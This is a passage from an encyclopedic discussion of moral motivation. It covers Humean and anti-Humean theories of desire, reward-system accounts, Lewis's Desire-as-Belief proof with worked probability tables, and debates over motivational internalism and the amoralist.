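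This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that anyone has such a state. Ana's belief and desire might be two states that usually occur together. If she came home exhausted, she might still think the neighbour ought to be warm but no longer care. McDowell's defenders can reply that the exhausted Ana no longer sees the situation as the virtuous person does. But if being moved is the only sign of seeing it that way, no case could count against their view.

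In *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, Sinhababu (2016) argues that a Humean view fits the experience of moral deliberation better than McDowell's does. Desire affects what people notice as well as what they do. In an example from Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), a hungry person walks into a kitchen and attends to the coconut cream pie rather than the wood grain of the table. Ana might likewise notice the cold because she already cares about her neighbours. McDowell would say that she cares because of how she sees the situation. Little thinks the dispute depends on larger theories of agency and responsibility, and therefore doubts that arguments about such cases can settle it.

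### Thin and thick desires

Shafer-Landau appeals to a case in which someone is wrong about what she wants. A woman convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer and enrols in law school. Her courses don't interest her, and after a summer working as a carpenter she discovers that she loves carpentry and drops out. Shafer-Landau thinks that she never wanted to be a lawyer, and that a false belief about her own desires led her to enrol and kept her going through a dreary year.

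The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two Humean answers. Perhaps the student did want to be a lawyer but lost the desire when she found out what studying law was like. Or perhaps another desire moved her, possibly one she was only half aware of, such as a desire to please her parents or to earn a lawyer's pay. Both answers are plausible, but it is a little worrying that Humeans can give such answers for any action. If the only evidence for the student's desire is that she enrolled, it isn't clear what we add by saying she had one.

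Whether action always needs a desire depends on what "desire" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the most widely held theory, on which wanting something is being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. We can call this thin desire. A thick desire also involves feelings and thoughts. Someone with a thick desire for tea tends to enjoy the prospect of tea, dislikes going without it, and keeps thinking about it.

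If "desire" means thin desire, the Humean theory of motivation is nearly trivial. Anyone who enrols in law school to become a lawyer was disposed to do what she thought would make her one. Nagel can agree, and so can anyone who thinks her belief created the disposition. If it means thick desire, the theory is a substantial claim about how minds work, and the law student may be a counterexample. Critics suspect Humeans of defending the thin version and then drawing conclusions that only the thick version supports.

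T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, uses a more ordinary case to cast doubt on the thick version. Someone has to tell a friend unwelcome news. We would normally say she has "no desire" to do it, and the thought of doing it doesn't keep striking her as attractive, but she does it anyway. Scanlon thinks she is moved by taking something, perhaps her friend's need to know, to be a reason. He thinks this is what moves people even when they do have a desire.

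The thin version has its own problem, which the American philosopher Warren Quinn raised in 1993. Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. Pober (2024) calls him Radioman in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*. It seems wrong to say that Radioman *wants* to turn radios on, so a bare disposition to act doesn't seem to be enough for a desire. Dennis Stampe gives a similar example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault. Out of nerves, this belief disposes her to serve that way, even though she doesn't want to double-fault.

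A Humean could insist that Radioman has a desire, though a strange one. But then the claim that every action involves a desire tells us very little, because Ana had a desire in this sense, and so does a man who sees no point in what he is doing. If the Humean says instead that Radioman has no desire, then he acts without one. She can add that he isn't acting for a reason, and that Smith's argument was only about people who are. This seems a fair reply, but we then have to ask what Radioman lacks. If he lacks any thought that there is something to be said for turning on a radio, the missing thought might be a belief, as Scanlon's account suggests.

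Some philosophers therefore make evaluation part of desire itself. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, describe the idea that desires are essentially motivating states as the main dogma about desire. They contrast it with the view, which they trace back at least to Aristotle, that to desire something is to see it as good. On some versions of this view, a desire is a perception of goodness, which can persist when one believes the thing isn't good. A simpler version identifies desiring something with believing it good, and faces a formal objection from David Lewis. On any of these versions, the Humean can still say that action needs a desire, but having a desire is much less distinct from judging something to be good.

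### Sinhababu's thick Humean theory

Neil Sinhababu accepts that the Humean theory is interesting only if it is about thick desires, and he defends it in that form. He argues that action requires a desire, and that no mental state is needed beyond a desire and a belief about means. He also argues that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. This second thesis is slightly narrower than the strong Humean premise. Hobbes's sudden love of geometry needn't count against it, since that love wasn't the conclusion of an argument.

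On this account, desires direct attention as well as motivate action. They also cause pleasure or displeasure when a person imagines getting what she wants or finds that she is more or less likely to get it. Vivid images strengthen desires. Of the two kinds of desire, positive desires cause delight or disappointment, and aversions cause relief or anxiety.

The distinction between positive desire and aversion helps with cases where people say they are doing what they have to do, not what they want to do. Suppose you have promised your students you would return their papers tomorrow, and friends invite you to a party tonight. The party seems exciting, but the thought of facing the students empty-handed makes you anxious. Sinhababu concludes that an aversion to breaking your promise keeps you at your desk. He treats Scanlon's case the same way. The person with bad news has no positive desire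 to deliver it, but her aversion to leaving her friend uninformed outweighs her aversion to upsetting him.

He also discusses a case from the American philosopher Stephen Darwall. Roberta grows up in a comfortable small town and has only a vague idea that there is suffering elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from brown lung disease and low wages and whose employers use illegal means to keep out unions. Shocked and dismayed, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall says that becoming vividly aware of the workers' situation was enough to move her, and that we needn't suppose she already wanted to relieve suffering.

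Sinhababu thinks Roberta's dismay is evidence of an earlier desire. People feel displeasure when they learn that things are further from what they want than they had thought. Roberta would feel this if she had always been averse to other people's suffering. The desire hadn't been apparent because nothing in her town had stirred it, much as most of us want our mothers to be safe but rarely think about it. Sinhababu then imagines Pinkerton, who is slightly sadistic and dislikes working-class people. He watches the same film, pictures the workers' lives just as clearly, and looks for a summer job helping the company break the union.

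Darwall can be right even though, as Pinkerton shows, the film and a vivid imagination don't move everyone in the same way. Perhaps Roberta came to believe that the workers were being wronged, and this belief produced her dismay and her new aim, while Pinkerton never formed the belief. Sinhababu rejects this explanation because it is less simple. Everyone agrees that hunger, thirst and lust are desires that move people to act. If desires of the same general kind also explain Roberta's case, we don't need a further process in which beliefs produce desires by themselves.

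*Humean Moral Motivation* (2013) gives two arguments for explaining moral action by beliefs and desires. First, other primates sometimes act altruistically, and the paper maintains that beliefs and desires explain this best. Since human morality presumably evolved from something similar, we should explain human moral action in the same way unless strong evidence tells against it. Second, the paper appeals to Morgan's Canon, the rule that we should credit an animal with a special psychological mechanism only if nothing else could produce its behaviour. Beliefs and desires could produce moral action, so we shouldn't posit a special power of moral beliefs to motivate action without a desire.

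Arguments from simplicity are reasonable but weaker than they may look. They favour the Humean theory only if it explains the cases as well as its rivals do, and to explain Roberta's case, Humeans have to posit a desire she had shown no sign of before the film. The theory also isn't very simple once we add the two kinds of desire and the effects of images and attention, though Sinhababu can fairly say that his opponents need these too.

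Sinhababu's conclusion is also more modest than Smith's. He claims only that human beings work this way, and he thinks other possible agents might not. He argues that this is enough to create a problem for combining cognitivism with internalism. Both are meant to be true of the moral judgments human beings actually make, so if beliefs alone never motivate human beings, the usual versions of the two can't both be true. But Sinhababu isn't thereby a noncognitivist. In *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018), he proposes instead to understand moral concepts in terms of feelings such as guilt and admiration.

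A claim about human psychology is less of a problem for a rationalist, since her own claim is about *rational* agents. If human beings were never moved by a moral requirement without a prior desire, she could say that they are not fully rational. That reply would disappoint her and leave her without human examples to support her view, but it would not be inconsistent.

### What reward systems show

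The brain sciences might help to show whether beliefs produce desires in human beings. Timothy Schroeder, Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols compared four models of moral motivation with standard neuroscience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their findings.

| Model | Where moral motivation starts | How well it fits the neuroscience, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentalist | A desire to do what is right, with beliefs about how to satisfy it | Well |
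| Cognitivist | A belief about what is right, independently of any earlier desire | Badly, because moral behaviour doesn't seem to be under the control of beliefs alone |
| Sentimentalist | An emotion such as compassion | Badly, unless emotions are partly made up of desires |
| Personalist | Good character, which includes knowledge, desires, emotions and habits | Well |

They conclude that the best theories will draw more on Hume or Aristotle than on Kant, though they admit that the science is incomplete and that defenders of the other theories have replies.

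Their case relies on the brain's reward system, a set of circuits that release the chemical dopamine and have close links to the areas that start movement. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly have built a theory of desire on it. Pober explains that the system constantly calculates how much reward the person is receiving and how much she can expect in the next moment. It raises the value it assigns to whatever brought the reward when more arrives than predicted, and lowers that value when less arrives. This is a form of learning, and it needn't be conscious.

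According to Arpaly and Schroeder, wanting something for its own sake is having the brain's reward system treat it as a reward. In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back in time as his partner steps towards him, and she smiles. If the smile makes his brain release a positive learning signal, then he wanted her to smile, or wanted something that the smile indicated, such as her approval. On this theory, Radioman's disposition to turn radios on isn't a desire, because it doesn't make their being on a reward for him.

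Pober argues that Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the wrong calculation. He imagines Marge, who has never tasted frogs' legs and is disgusted by the thought of them. She tries some at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. If wanting something means being set up to find it rewarding when you get it, Marge seems to have wanted frogs' legs before the party. Pober therefore identifies desires with the system's *expectations* of reward. On his theory, Marge acquires the desire only once she has learned to expect something good.

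The difference matters for addiction. Addicts' reward systems consistently predict more reward from the drug than it delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a mistaken prediction, not a desire, and infer that addicts may be less responsible for what they do because their behaviour doesn't come from what they want for its own sake. On Pober's theory, the inflated expectation is itself a desire, so this argument fails.

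If either theory is right, the Humean theory of motivation is no longer trivial, because a desire is a state of a particular brain system and we can ask whether people ever act without one. They may well never do so, although some researchers dispute that these dopamine circuits compute reward at all. But that would count only against the view that moral beliefs cause action without involving desire, and not against Nagel's view that they cause action by producing desires.

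The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* describes a disagreement between Nagel and the Humeans over whether a belief about what one ought to do can cause a desire that doesn't serve an earlier one. To find out, we would need to know both whether the reward system is active when people act and what can change the values in it. The system takes in many kinds of representations, including thoughts and perceptions. If coming to believe that she ought to help raised the reward that Ana's brain expected from the neighbour being warm, we would find the system active whether or not an older desire had played a part.

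## Whether believing something good could be the same as wanting it

If believing something good were the same as wanting it, a moral belief could by itself move people to act. Ana's belief that it would be good for her neighbour to be warm would just be her desire that the neighbour be warm. The American philosopher David Lewis used the mathematics of decision theory to try to refute a precise version of this idea, first in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and then in a 1996 sequel.

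Lewis sided with Hume. In *Desire as belief II* (reprinted 1999), he takes Hume to mean that belief is the slave of desire, in that our actions serve our values according to our degrees of belief. Lewis's opponent thinks a rational person wants a thing exactly as much as she is confident that it would be good. In symbols, V(A) = P(G), where V(A) is how much she wants A to be true, G is the proposition that A would be good, and P(G) is her degree of belief in G.

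The thesis is only about rational people. As Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, ordinary experience of confused desires would be enough to refute it as a claim about everyone, without any proof.

### Expected value and updating

Suppose Ana's neighbour may move in with her son. Let A be the proposition that she moves and G the proposition that it would be good if she did. Ana thinks the move is as likely as not, so P(A) = 0.5. She has doubts about whether it would be good, with P(G) = 0.4. She takes the two to be independent, so hearing that the neighbour is moving wouldn't change her mind about whether it would be good.

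Decision theorists measure how much someone wants something to happen by its expected value, which is the average value of the different ways it could happen, each weighted by how likely it is if the thing does happen. For example, a ticket with a one in ten chance of winning £50 has an expected value of £5. Suppose the neighbour's move is worth 1 to Ana if it is good and 0 if it isn't. Ana thinks that if the neighbour moves, there is a 40% chance that this is good, so the move's expected value, V(A), is 0.4. That equals P(G), the probability she gives to the move being good, as the thesis requires.

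Ana also needs a rule for changing her mind. Under the standard rule, a person who learns something for certain drops every possibility it rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, so that they again add up to 1. If you learn that a die has landed on an even number, you drop one, three and five, and the probability of each remaining number rises from a sixth to a third.

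### The proof

A nurse who knows the family well now tells Ana that either the neighbour is moving or it would be good if she moved, or both. Suppose Ana learns only this.

| Possibility | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| She moves, and moving is good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| She moves, and moving isn't good | 0.3 | 3/7 |
| She stays, though moving would be good | 0.2 | 2/7 |
| She stays, and moving wouldn't be good | 0.3 | 0 |

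The nurse's remark had a probability of 0.7, so Ana divides each remaining figure by 0.7. P(G) rises from 0.4 to 4/7, or about 0.57. But V(A) depends only on the two rows in which the neighbour moves. The remark rules out neither row and leaves their ratio at two to three, so V(A) stays at 0.4 and the equation no longer holds.

Ana is now more confident that moving would be good, but only because of the nurse's remark. If she then heard that the neighbour was moving, that alone would explain the remark, and her confidence would fall back to 0.4.

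The thesis itself requires A and G to be independent. *Counterfactual desire as belief* (Williams, 2010) sets out a version of the argument that starts with someone learning A. V(A) doesn't change, because she had already worked it out on the supposition that A is true. If the equation holds both before and after, P(G) can't change either, so A and G must be independent. The thesis therefore requires every rational person to treat A and G as independent at all times, but someone who learns "A or G" can no longer do so. Lewis concluded that we should give up the thesis and keep the rule for updating.

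The proof fails in some special cases. If Ana were already certain that the move would be good, the nurse's remark couldn't make her more confident. The equation can also hold for one person at one time, though this has odd results. In *The deontic logic of Desire as Belief*, Schwarz imagines Frederic, who wants only that whatever ought to be the case is the case, and who wants each thing in proportion to his confidence that it ought to be the case. Suppose Frederic thinks that all would be as it should be whether the neighbour lived with her son or with her daughter. Schwarz's reasoning implies that Frederic must be certain that she ought to live with her son but also think it possible that she ought not to, so he has to believe that there may be moral dilemmas.

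Lewis's proof relied on several assumptions. He measured desire by evidential expected value, which counts what A would be a sign of as well as what it would bring about. He assumed that things are either good or not good, with no degrees, although he also offered versions of the proof for degrees of goodness. And he assumed that learning something never changes the value of a complete possibility, one that settles every question, including what is good. He argued that such a possibility includes its own hypothesis about goodness. If it specifies that pain is the only good and that we will all be in agony for ever, we have to rate it highly. Our conviction that pain isn't good only makes us think the possibility very unlikely.

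Some philosophers thought the result was very important. Graham Oddie called it "a massive problem for realism about value" (quoted in Campbell 2017, *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*).

### How good it would be if it happened

In *Defending desire-as-belief*, Huw Price (1989) suggested a small change to the equation, replacing P(G) with P(G given A), the person's confidence that A would be good, supposing it happens. Before the nurse spoke, this was 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4. Afterwards it was 2/7 divided by 5/7, which is still 0.4. V(A) is 0.4 both times, so Price's equation holds in the case that refuted the original.

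Lewis answered that Price's equation is a different thesis, which he called Desire by Necessity. When a possibility is complete enough to settle whether it is itself good, Price's equation gives it a value of 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't. The value of the neighbour's moving is then the probability, given that she moves, that one of the good possibilities is actual. So every rational person wants the same thing, that something good happens, and wants anything else only so far as it makes this likely.

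According to Campbell, Lewis did not try to refute Desire by Necessity and even called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic". But he thought it was "not the right form" of anti-Humeanism. On Campbell's reconstruction, Lewis wanted an opponent who says beliefs fix desires but allows that rational people with the same evidence can want different things. Desire by Necessity doesn't allow this. Campbell presumes that Lewis, as a committed Humean, saw no real chance that it was true.

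A moral rationalist might welcome this answer, because Desire by Necessity fits the view of Smith's desire-rationalist, who thinks that reason requires everyone to have certain desires. But the rationalist still has to show that reason does require them, and Price's equation doesn't help with that.

Campbell thinks that Lewis's original proof fails too. He argues that if the thesis is true, Ana's confidence in G must always equal the probability that something good happens given that the neighbour moves. It would then be a mistake to treat G, as the table does, as an ordinary proposition whose probability can rise to 4/7. Lewis could have answered that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way, as he had argued in 1976. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument, and a disputed one. But his defence may create a serious problem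 for the cognitivist, because some philosophers who accept Lewis's 1976 result about "if" sentences conclude that such sentences don't state facts, and a cognitivist could hardly say the same about "It would be good if she moved".

### Degrees of goodness

Price's equation, like the original, treats everything as either good or not good. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this is a mistake whatever we think of Lewis's proof. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall off your boat and may drown. You are 90% certain that saving Ann would be good, so the simple thesis gives her rescue a value of 0.9. You also think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving only Ann. By this they mean, roughly, that you would be indifferent between saving only Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. Saving both should then have a value of about 1.8, but no probability can be higher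 than 1.

A defender of the simple thesis could say you are 95% sure it would be good if both were saved. But that would imply that once Ann was safe, you would hardly care whether Bob was.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids the problem by letting goodness come in degrees. He says that a rational person wants a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, which is the sum of each degree of goodness multiplied by the probability that things will be good to that degree if the thing happens. If saving one friend is good to degree 10 and saving both to degree 20, a person can easily be sure of both judgments and still want the second outcome twice as much. Broome's equation also still holds after the nurse's remark, for the same reason that Price's does.

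It is less clear that the equation helps anyone against Hume. Broome thinks both sides should accept it, because they can still disagree about what makes one outcome better than another. Humeans say goodness ultimately depends on people's desires, and anti-Humeans deny this. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the equation follows from the standard formula for expected value once we grade possibilities by how good they are. Even so, the equation may not hold. According to *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, both that thesis and Broome's can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

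### Letting "good" pick out different things

Another way to keep the equation is to deny that G is the same proposition before and after the nurse speaks. "I am tired" expresses different propositions when different people say it. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, suggest that "good" may work similarly, with its meaning depending partly on the speaker's state of mind. On a simple subjectivist view, for instance, when Ana calls the move good, she is saying that she approves of it. The old proposition now has a probability of 4/7, but the sentence "It would be good if she moved" might express a new proposition with a probability of 0.4.

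Lewis had anticipated this and thought it too easy. For almost any degree of desire, we can find a proposition whose probability happens to match it, but the match gives us no reason to think that this is the proposition that the move would be good.

Hájek and Pettit answer that some moral theories make the shift for independent reasons. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think the right act is the one with the best expected results given the agent's degrees of belief. A doctor who prescribes the drug that her evidence favours does the right thing in this sense, even if the patient reacts badly. The right act for her changes as her evidence does.

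This is plausible for rightness, and a realist can accept it. It is much less attractive for goodness, since whether the neighbour would be better off with her son doesn't seem to depend on Ana's state of mind. The view also has a familiar problem with disagreement. If Ana and Ben each report only their own approval, they don't contradict each other when one calls the move good and the other denies it. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume they think alike can treat such a difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

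### Changing the decision theory

Lewis measures how much someone desires something by roughly how welcome the news of it would be. An umbrella by the door may be unwelcome news because it suggests rain, but hiding the umbrella won't prevent the rain. Lewis agreed that people should choose acts by what those acts would cause, but he kept news value as the measure of desire. Byrne and Hájek suggest in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) that the anti-Humean could measure desire by causal effects too.

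The neighbour's case shows why this might work. Suppose Ana could bring about the move, and that her doing so would not affect whether it would be good. After the nurse's remark, she is 4/7 confident that the move would be good, so its causal expected value is also 4/7 and the equation holds.

Williams doubts that this is a general solution. He shows that the proof can be rebuilt within popular versions of causal decision theory, and he criticizes the version in which it can't on separate grounds. One of his arguments concerns people who know all the objective chances, and it works only if there is a chance between 0 and 1 that the move would be good. There might be such a chance if Ana is unsure how the son will behave, but that is harder to believe if she is unsure whether company matters more than independence.

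Williams himself would rather question whether a rational person can always learn one thing and nothing more. Perhaps Ana can't take in what the nurse says without also reconsidering what would be good for the neighbour. People often learn this way, but it seems a stretch to say that she *couldn't* learn only what the nurse told her.

Bradley and Stefánsson object instead to the assumption of fixed values. If desirability is news value, a thing becomes neutral once you are sure of it. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day won't be excited to hear that she will. V(A) can therefore change when Ana learns A, and Lewis can't show that A and G must be independent. The nurse's remark might also shift what counts as neutral, so V(A) need not stay at 0.4. This objection blocks the proof, but it doesn't show that V(A) would rise to exactly 4/7, as the simple thesis requires. *Desires, beliefs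 and conditional desirability* notes that Richard Jeffrey, who devised the decision theory Lewis used, accepted a thesis that implies the same assumption.

In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) keep the values fixed but separate facts from evaluations. They apply the thesis only to purely factual propositions and let people update only on factual information. "Either she is moving or it would be good if she did" mixes fact and evaluation, so it doesn't count as purely factual. They prove that the equation can then hold after every permitted update, provided a person's factual and evaluative beliefs are independent.

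That is a demanding condition. If Ana learned that the son drinks heavily, she ought to become less confident that the move would be good. Bradley and List accept that the least objectionable version of their thesis covers only complete factual descriptions, which already specify how much the son drinks. They add that where facts and evaluations are connected, little reason remains to expect values to stay fixed.

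### Belief as a cause of desire

Even if Lewis's proof is sound, it doesn't refute Nagel's view that a belief can produce a desire. The proof refutes the claim that how much someone wants something always equals how confident they are that it is good. Hájek and Pettit note that it also works against looser versions of this claim, on which desire is roughly equal or proportional to belief. Nagel's view doesn't require any fixed relation between the two, so coming to believe that the move would be good might make Ana want it a great deal and Ben only slightly.

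The proof doesn't settle the dispute over the Humean theory of motivation either. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a Humean such as Smith could accept the simple thesis as a requirement of reason and still hold that beliefs and desires are separate states.

The proof may not help noncognitivists, because, as Williams observes, some of them seem committed to the same equation. If believing that the move would be good is just wanting it, Ana's confidence that it would be good should match how much she wants it. A noncognitivist could reply that this confidence is not a real degree of belief and need not obey the rules of probability. But they would then have to explain what Ana learns when the nurse tells her that either the neighbour is moving or it would be good if she did. This is a version of Geach's problem, because the nurse uses the word "good" without calling anything good.

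## Whether a person can judge an act wrong and not care

The noncognitivist's other premise is motivational internalism. Suppose Ben tells Ana the next morning, "You're right, it was wrong of me to leave her in the cold." But he isn't sorry, he would do the same tonight, and he feels no pull to do otherwise. He may be lying, but if he could be sincere, internalism is false, at least in its simplest form.

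Philosophers call that form, which allows no exceptions, simple internalism. Faraci and McPherson point out that the claim is weak in one way, since it requires only some motivation, but very strong in another, since it requires that motivation in every possible case. A person who gives in to temptation is therefore no counterexample, because she may still have some motivation to resist. But even thousands of examples of people acting on their moral judgments wouldn't prove that the motivation is always there.

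One reason to believe internalism is that when people's words and conduct conflict, we often trust the conduct. If a colleague says that eating meat is wrong but orders steak every night without discomfort, we begin to doubt that he thinks so. Faraci and McPherson count this as evidence for internalism, but only indirect evidence. It shows what people assume about moral judgments, and those assumptions might be false, or true only in most cases.

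### When people change their minds

Smith's best-known argument, like Schroeder's example of the friend and the charity collector, starts from what happens when someone is persuaded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong, joins protests outside a local clinic and tries to dissuade women from going in. After long discussion, Thomson convinces her that abortion is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting. If she is a good and strong-willed person, her motives will change with her judgment.

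An internalist can explain this by the nature of moral judgment. An externalist has to explain it by something else about Jones, presumably a desire she has because she is a good person. It can't be her desire to prevent abortions, because that desire itself changed. Smith thinks that only a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is general enough to redirect her every time she changes her mind.

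He then argues that this is the wrong desire to attribute to good people. On the externalist's account, as Smith understands it, Ana wants her neighbour to be warm because she wants to do what is right and believes that helping her neighbour is right. Good people, Smith says, care directly about justice, equality and the welfare of those they love. He says that caring directly only about doing what one believes to be right is "a fetish or moral vice".

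David Copp, an American philosopher, replies that a good person can want to do what is right and also care directly about her neighbour. He sees nothing fetishistic in wanting to do the right thing. He adds that the externalist doesn't need to appeal to this desire, because Ana might be disposed to start wanting whatever she comes to believe is right, without deriving that new desire from a standing aim of doing right. Copp also doubts whether people's motives follow their moral judgments as regularly as Smith's argument assumes.

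Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, another externalist, defends a desire closer to the one Smith attacks. On her view, a good person wants to be moral, and this includes wanting to be honest, fair and kind. The desire helps move her from judging that she ought to do something to wanting to do it, but she need not think about the desire at the time. Ana can respond directly to her neighbour's need without telling herself that it's the right thing to do. And a concern that began as a way of being moral can stop depending on the desire to be moral, so that Ana would go on caring about her neighbour even if she lost interest in morality.

 

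These replies fit common experience. When Ana is tired and has come to dislike her neighbour, a wish to do the right thing may be all that gets her up the stairs, and few would think worse of her for it. The same wish helps explain Jones's case. Someone who gives up a cause because she has heard better arguments presumably cared about getting the question right as well as about the cause.

Smith's argument also starts from what we expect of good and strong-willed people. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't rule out someone who is neither and who makes moral judgments without being moved by them.

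Other critics look at people who do have motives. Andrew Sneddon describes people who do what they judge right, but only for nonmoral reasons, as Ana would if she took the heater round just to impress the other tenants. He thinks they make genuine moral judgments and need not be irrational. Nick Zangwill points to cases where motivation is reduced rather than absent. If someone can stay just as sure that she ought to help while caring less and less, the strength of her motive doesn't depend only on her confidence.

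### The criminal and the contented amoralist

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a criminal fakes remorse in court and calls his crime "wrong", hoping for leniency. Hare argued that such people use moral words as if in inverted commas. On this view, the criminal means that his act is of the kind other people call wrong, and he isn't making a moral judgment of his own.

This explanation fits the criminal but doesn't obviously fit everyone. Imagine a contented amoralist who enjoys arguing about ethics. He concludes that eating meat is wrong, defends his conclusion well, and then eats a steak without a qualm. He can't be reporting what the people around him call wrong, because nearly all of them think eating meat is fine. An internalist could say that he is only describing what follows from a moral outlook he doesn't share. But the only sign that he doesn't share it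 is that he is unmoved, so critics such as Svavarsdóttir and the American philosopher Adina Roskies find this reply ad hoc.

Smith prefers to say that amoralists haven't mastered moral concepts. He compares them to a person blind from birth who has learned to apply colour words correctly with the help of a device. We may doubt that she fully grasps what "red" means. The comparison suggests that using a word reliably might not be enough for understanding it. But it doesn't show that understanding a moral word requires the motive the amoralist lacks.

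Externalists must also explain why the contented amoralist seems strange. Svavarsdóttir's explanation is that we expect people who bother to make moral judgments to have some commitment to morality. The strangeness should fade once we hear why an uncommitted person might bother. The steak-eater, for example, might like winning arguments. Other externalists appeal to what speakers convey beyond the meaning of their words. Someone who calls a film good usually conveys that she has seen it, though that isn't part of what "good" means. Calling an act wrong may similarly convey opposition to it.

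Svavarsdóttir also argues that internalists have the burden of proof, because they rule out one possible explanation of how such a person behaves. This argument seems less convincing, because any claim about what a concept requires rules out some explanations, and that alone doesn't make it suspect.

Part of the difficulty is that "ought" can be read in two ways. Faraci and McPherson separate judgments about what one *morally* ought to do from judgments that settle what to do, all things considered. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus holds, roughly, that justice is whatever serves the powerful, so it isn't surprising that considerations of justice don't move him. Ben might likewise think that he morally ought to go but has no reason to. It is harder to imagine him concluding that he ought to go, all things considered, and still feeling nothing. Faraci and McPherson suggest that even this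 might be possible for someone who thinks that doing as she ought would mean sacrificing everything she cares about.

Moral rationalism is compatible with the existence of someone like Thrasymachus, who thinks that morality gives him no reason to act. Rationalists think he is mistaken, and they accept that people can fail to see their reasons.

### The depressed person

Now suppose that Ana becomes deeply depressed. She is as sure as ever that she ought to look in on her neighbour, but she feels no inclination to move. The philosopher Michael Stocker thought in 1979 that such cases were unsurprising.

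A defender of simple internalism can say that Ana still has a motive, too faint for even her to notice. That may be true, but if undetectable motives count, no depressed person could ever be a counterexample. Michael Cholbi replies, more convincingly, that actual depression doesn't involve the complete loss of moral motivation that the example assumes. Depressed people often feel guilty about what they have left undone, and it is hard to see why they would if they no longer cared.

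Most internalists have changed the thesis instead. According to *conditional internalism*, anyone who judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it if she is in a certain condition. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* distinguishes three main proposals about what that condition is:

- She is psychologically normal. Depression, exhaustion and apathy then explain why a judgment fails to move someone.
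- She is practically rational, as Smith and Korsgaard hold. An unmoved person then fails to respond to her own beliefs about what she has reason to do.
- She is morally perceptive, as McDowell's virtuous person is.

Each proposal deals with Ana's depression, but the contented amoralist is harder to explain. He sleeps well, enjoys his work and pursues his aims efficiently. If we call him abnormal simply because his moral judgments don't move him, conditional internalism becomes trivially true, because it excludes by definition anyone whose moral judgments fail to motivate. To avoid this, the internalist must say what counts as normal without appealing to moral motivation, and then explain why moral judgments motivate people who are normal in that sense.

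The proposal about rationality comes closest to succeeding. It does seem irrational to think that one has a good reason to act and be completely indifferent to it. But the amoralist is irrational in this way only if, in judging that he morally ought to do something, he judges that he has a reason to do it. If he thinks morality gives him no reasons, he isn't failing by his own standards. So this version of internalism relies on a link between morality and reasons that the rationalist has to defend separately.

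### The aid worker who stops caring

Suppose a woman spends twenty years as an aid worker because she thinks a life of service is good. Then she gradually stops caring about other people. She isn't depressed; she takes up sailing and thinks cheerfully about her own comfort. When someone asks about her old job, she says that a life of service is good but that she no longer cares. It seems natural to say that her opinion no longer motivates her, though she still holds it.

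Many people are less willing to accept that someone holds the moral opinion if he says the same words but has never cared about anyone else. Pairs of cases like this have led some philosophers to *deferred internalism*, the view that a moral judgment must either motivate the person who makes it or be suitably connected to other moral judgments that come with motivation.

The other judgments might be her own earlier ones. Simon Blackburn discusses Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who turns against the good he once served. The judgments might also be other people's. Tresan's test is whether such beliefs come with motivation in the believer's community. James Dreier accepts either connection, so a man who has never cared could still make moral judgments if he learned the practice from people who often act on theirs.

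A more extreme case supports the communal version. The people of an imaginary island sort acts into "right" and "wrong" much as we do, but none of them has ever been moved by the distinction. Do they have moral opinions, or only a system of classification, like a birdwatcher's? Several internalists think their view is most plausible here. But Joshua Gert and Alfred Mele maintain that we can imagine amoralists without any background of motivated people. Matthew Bedke replies that those who think so are tacitly imagining such a background.

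It's hard to see how either side could win this exchange. We may have little reason to translate the islanders' word as "wrong". That might explain why we hesitate to say they judge acts wrong, even if motivation isn't part of moral judgment.

### What is left for the noncognitivist

Simple internalism would help the noncognitivist, because it is hard for a cognitivist to explain. A cognitivist could try supposing that everyone who makes moral judgments also wants to do what she ought, but Faraci and McPherson ask why that should be true of every *possible* person who makes them.

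The weaker theses don't support noncognitivism nearly as well. If Ana can judge that she ought to help while depressed and unmoved, her judgment might be the kind of belief that moves people only when their minds are working properly.

Noncognitivists reply that desires can be dormant too. While Ana is asleep, she still wants her neighbour to be warm, just as a vase packed in foam is still fragile. Blackburn, Gibbard and others hold versions of this account, on which a moral judgment is a disposition to be motivated that shows itself only in normal conditions. The account explains rather well why a depressed person's moral judgments may stop moving her. She may also stop eating food she likes and ringing friends she loves, so depression affects her moral judgments in the same way as her desires.

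The aid worker is a harder case for the noncognitivist, because nothing seems to be suppressing her desires in general. If visiting her old clinic would revive her concern, we could say it had only been dormant. But if nothing would revive it, she seems to have no disposition to care left, and the noncognitivist has to deny that she still thinks a life of service is good.

Bedke and Gunnar Björnsson have explored a more promising idea, that moral judgments have the *function* of producing action. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, and the aid worker's judgment could likewise keep its function after it stopped moving her. But a belief might also have the function of producing action, so it isn't clear that the idea favours noncognitivism.

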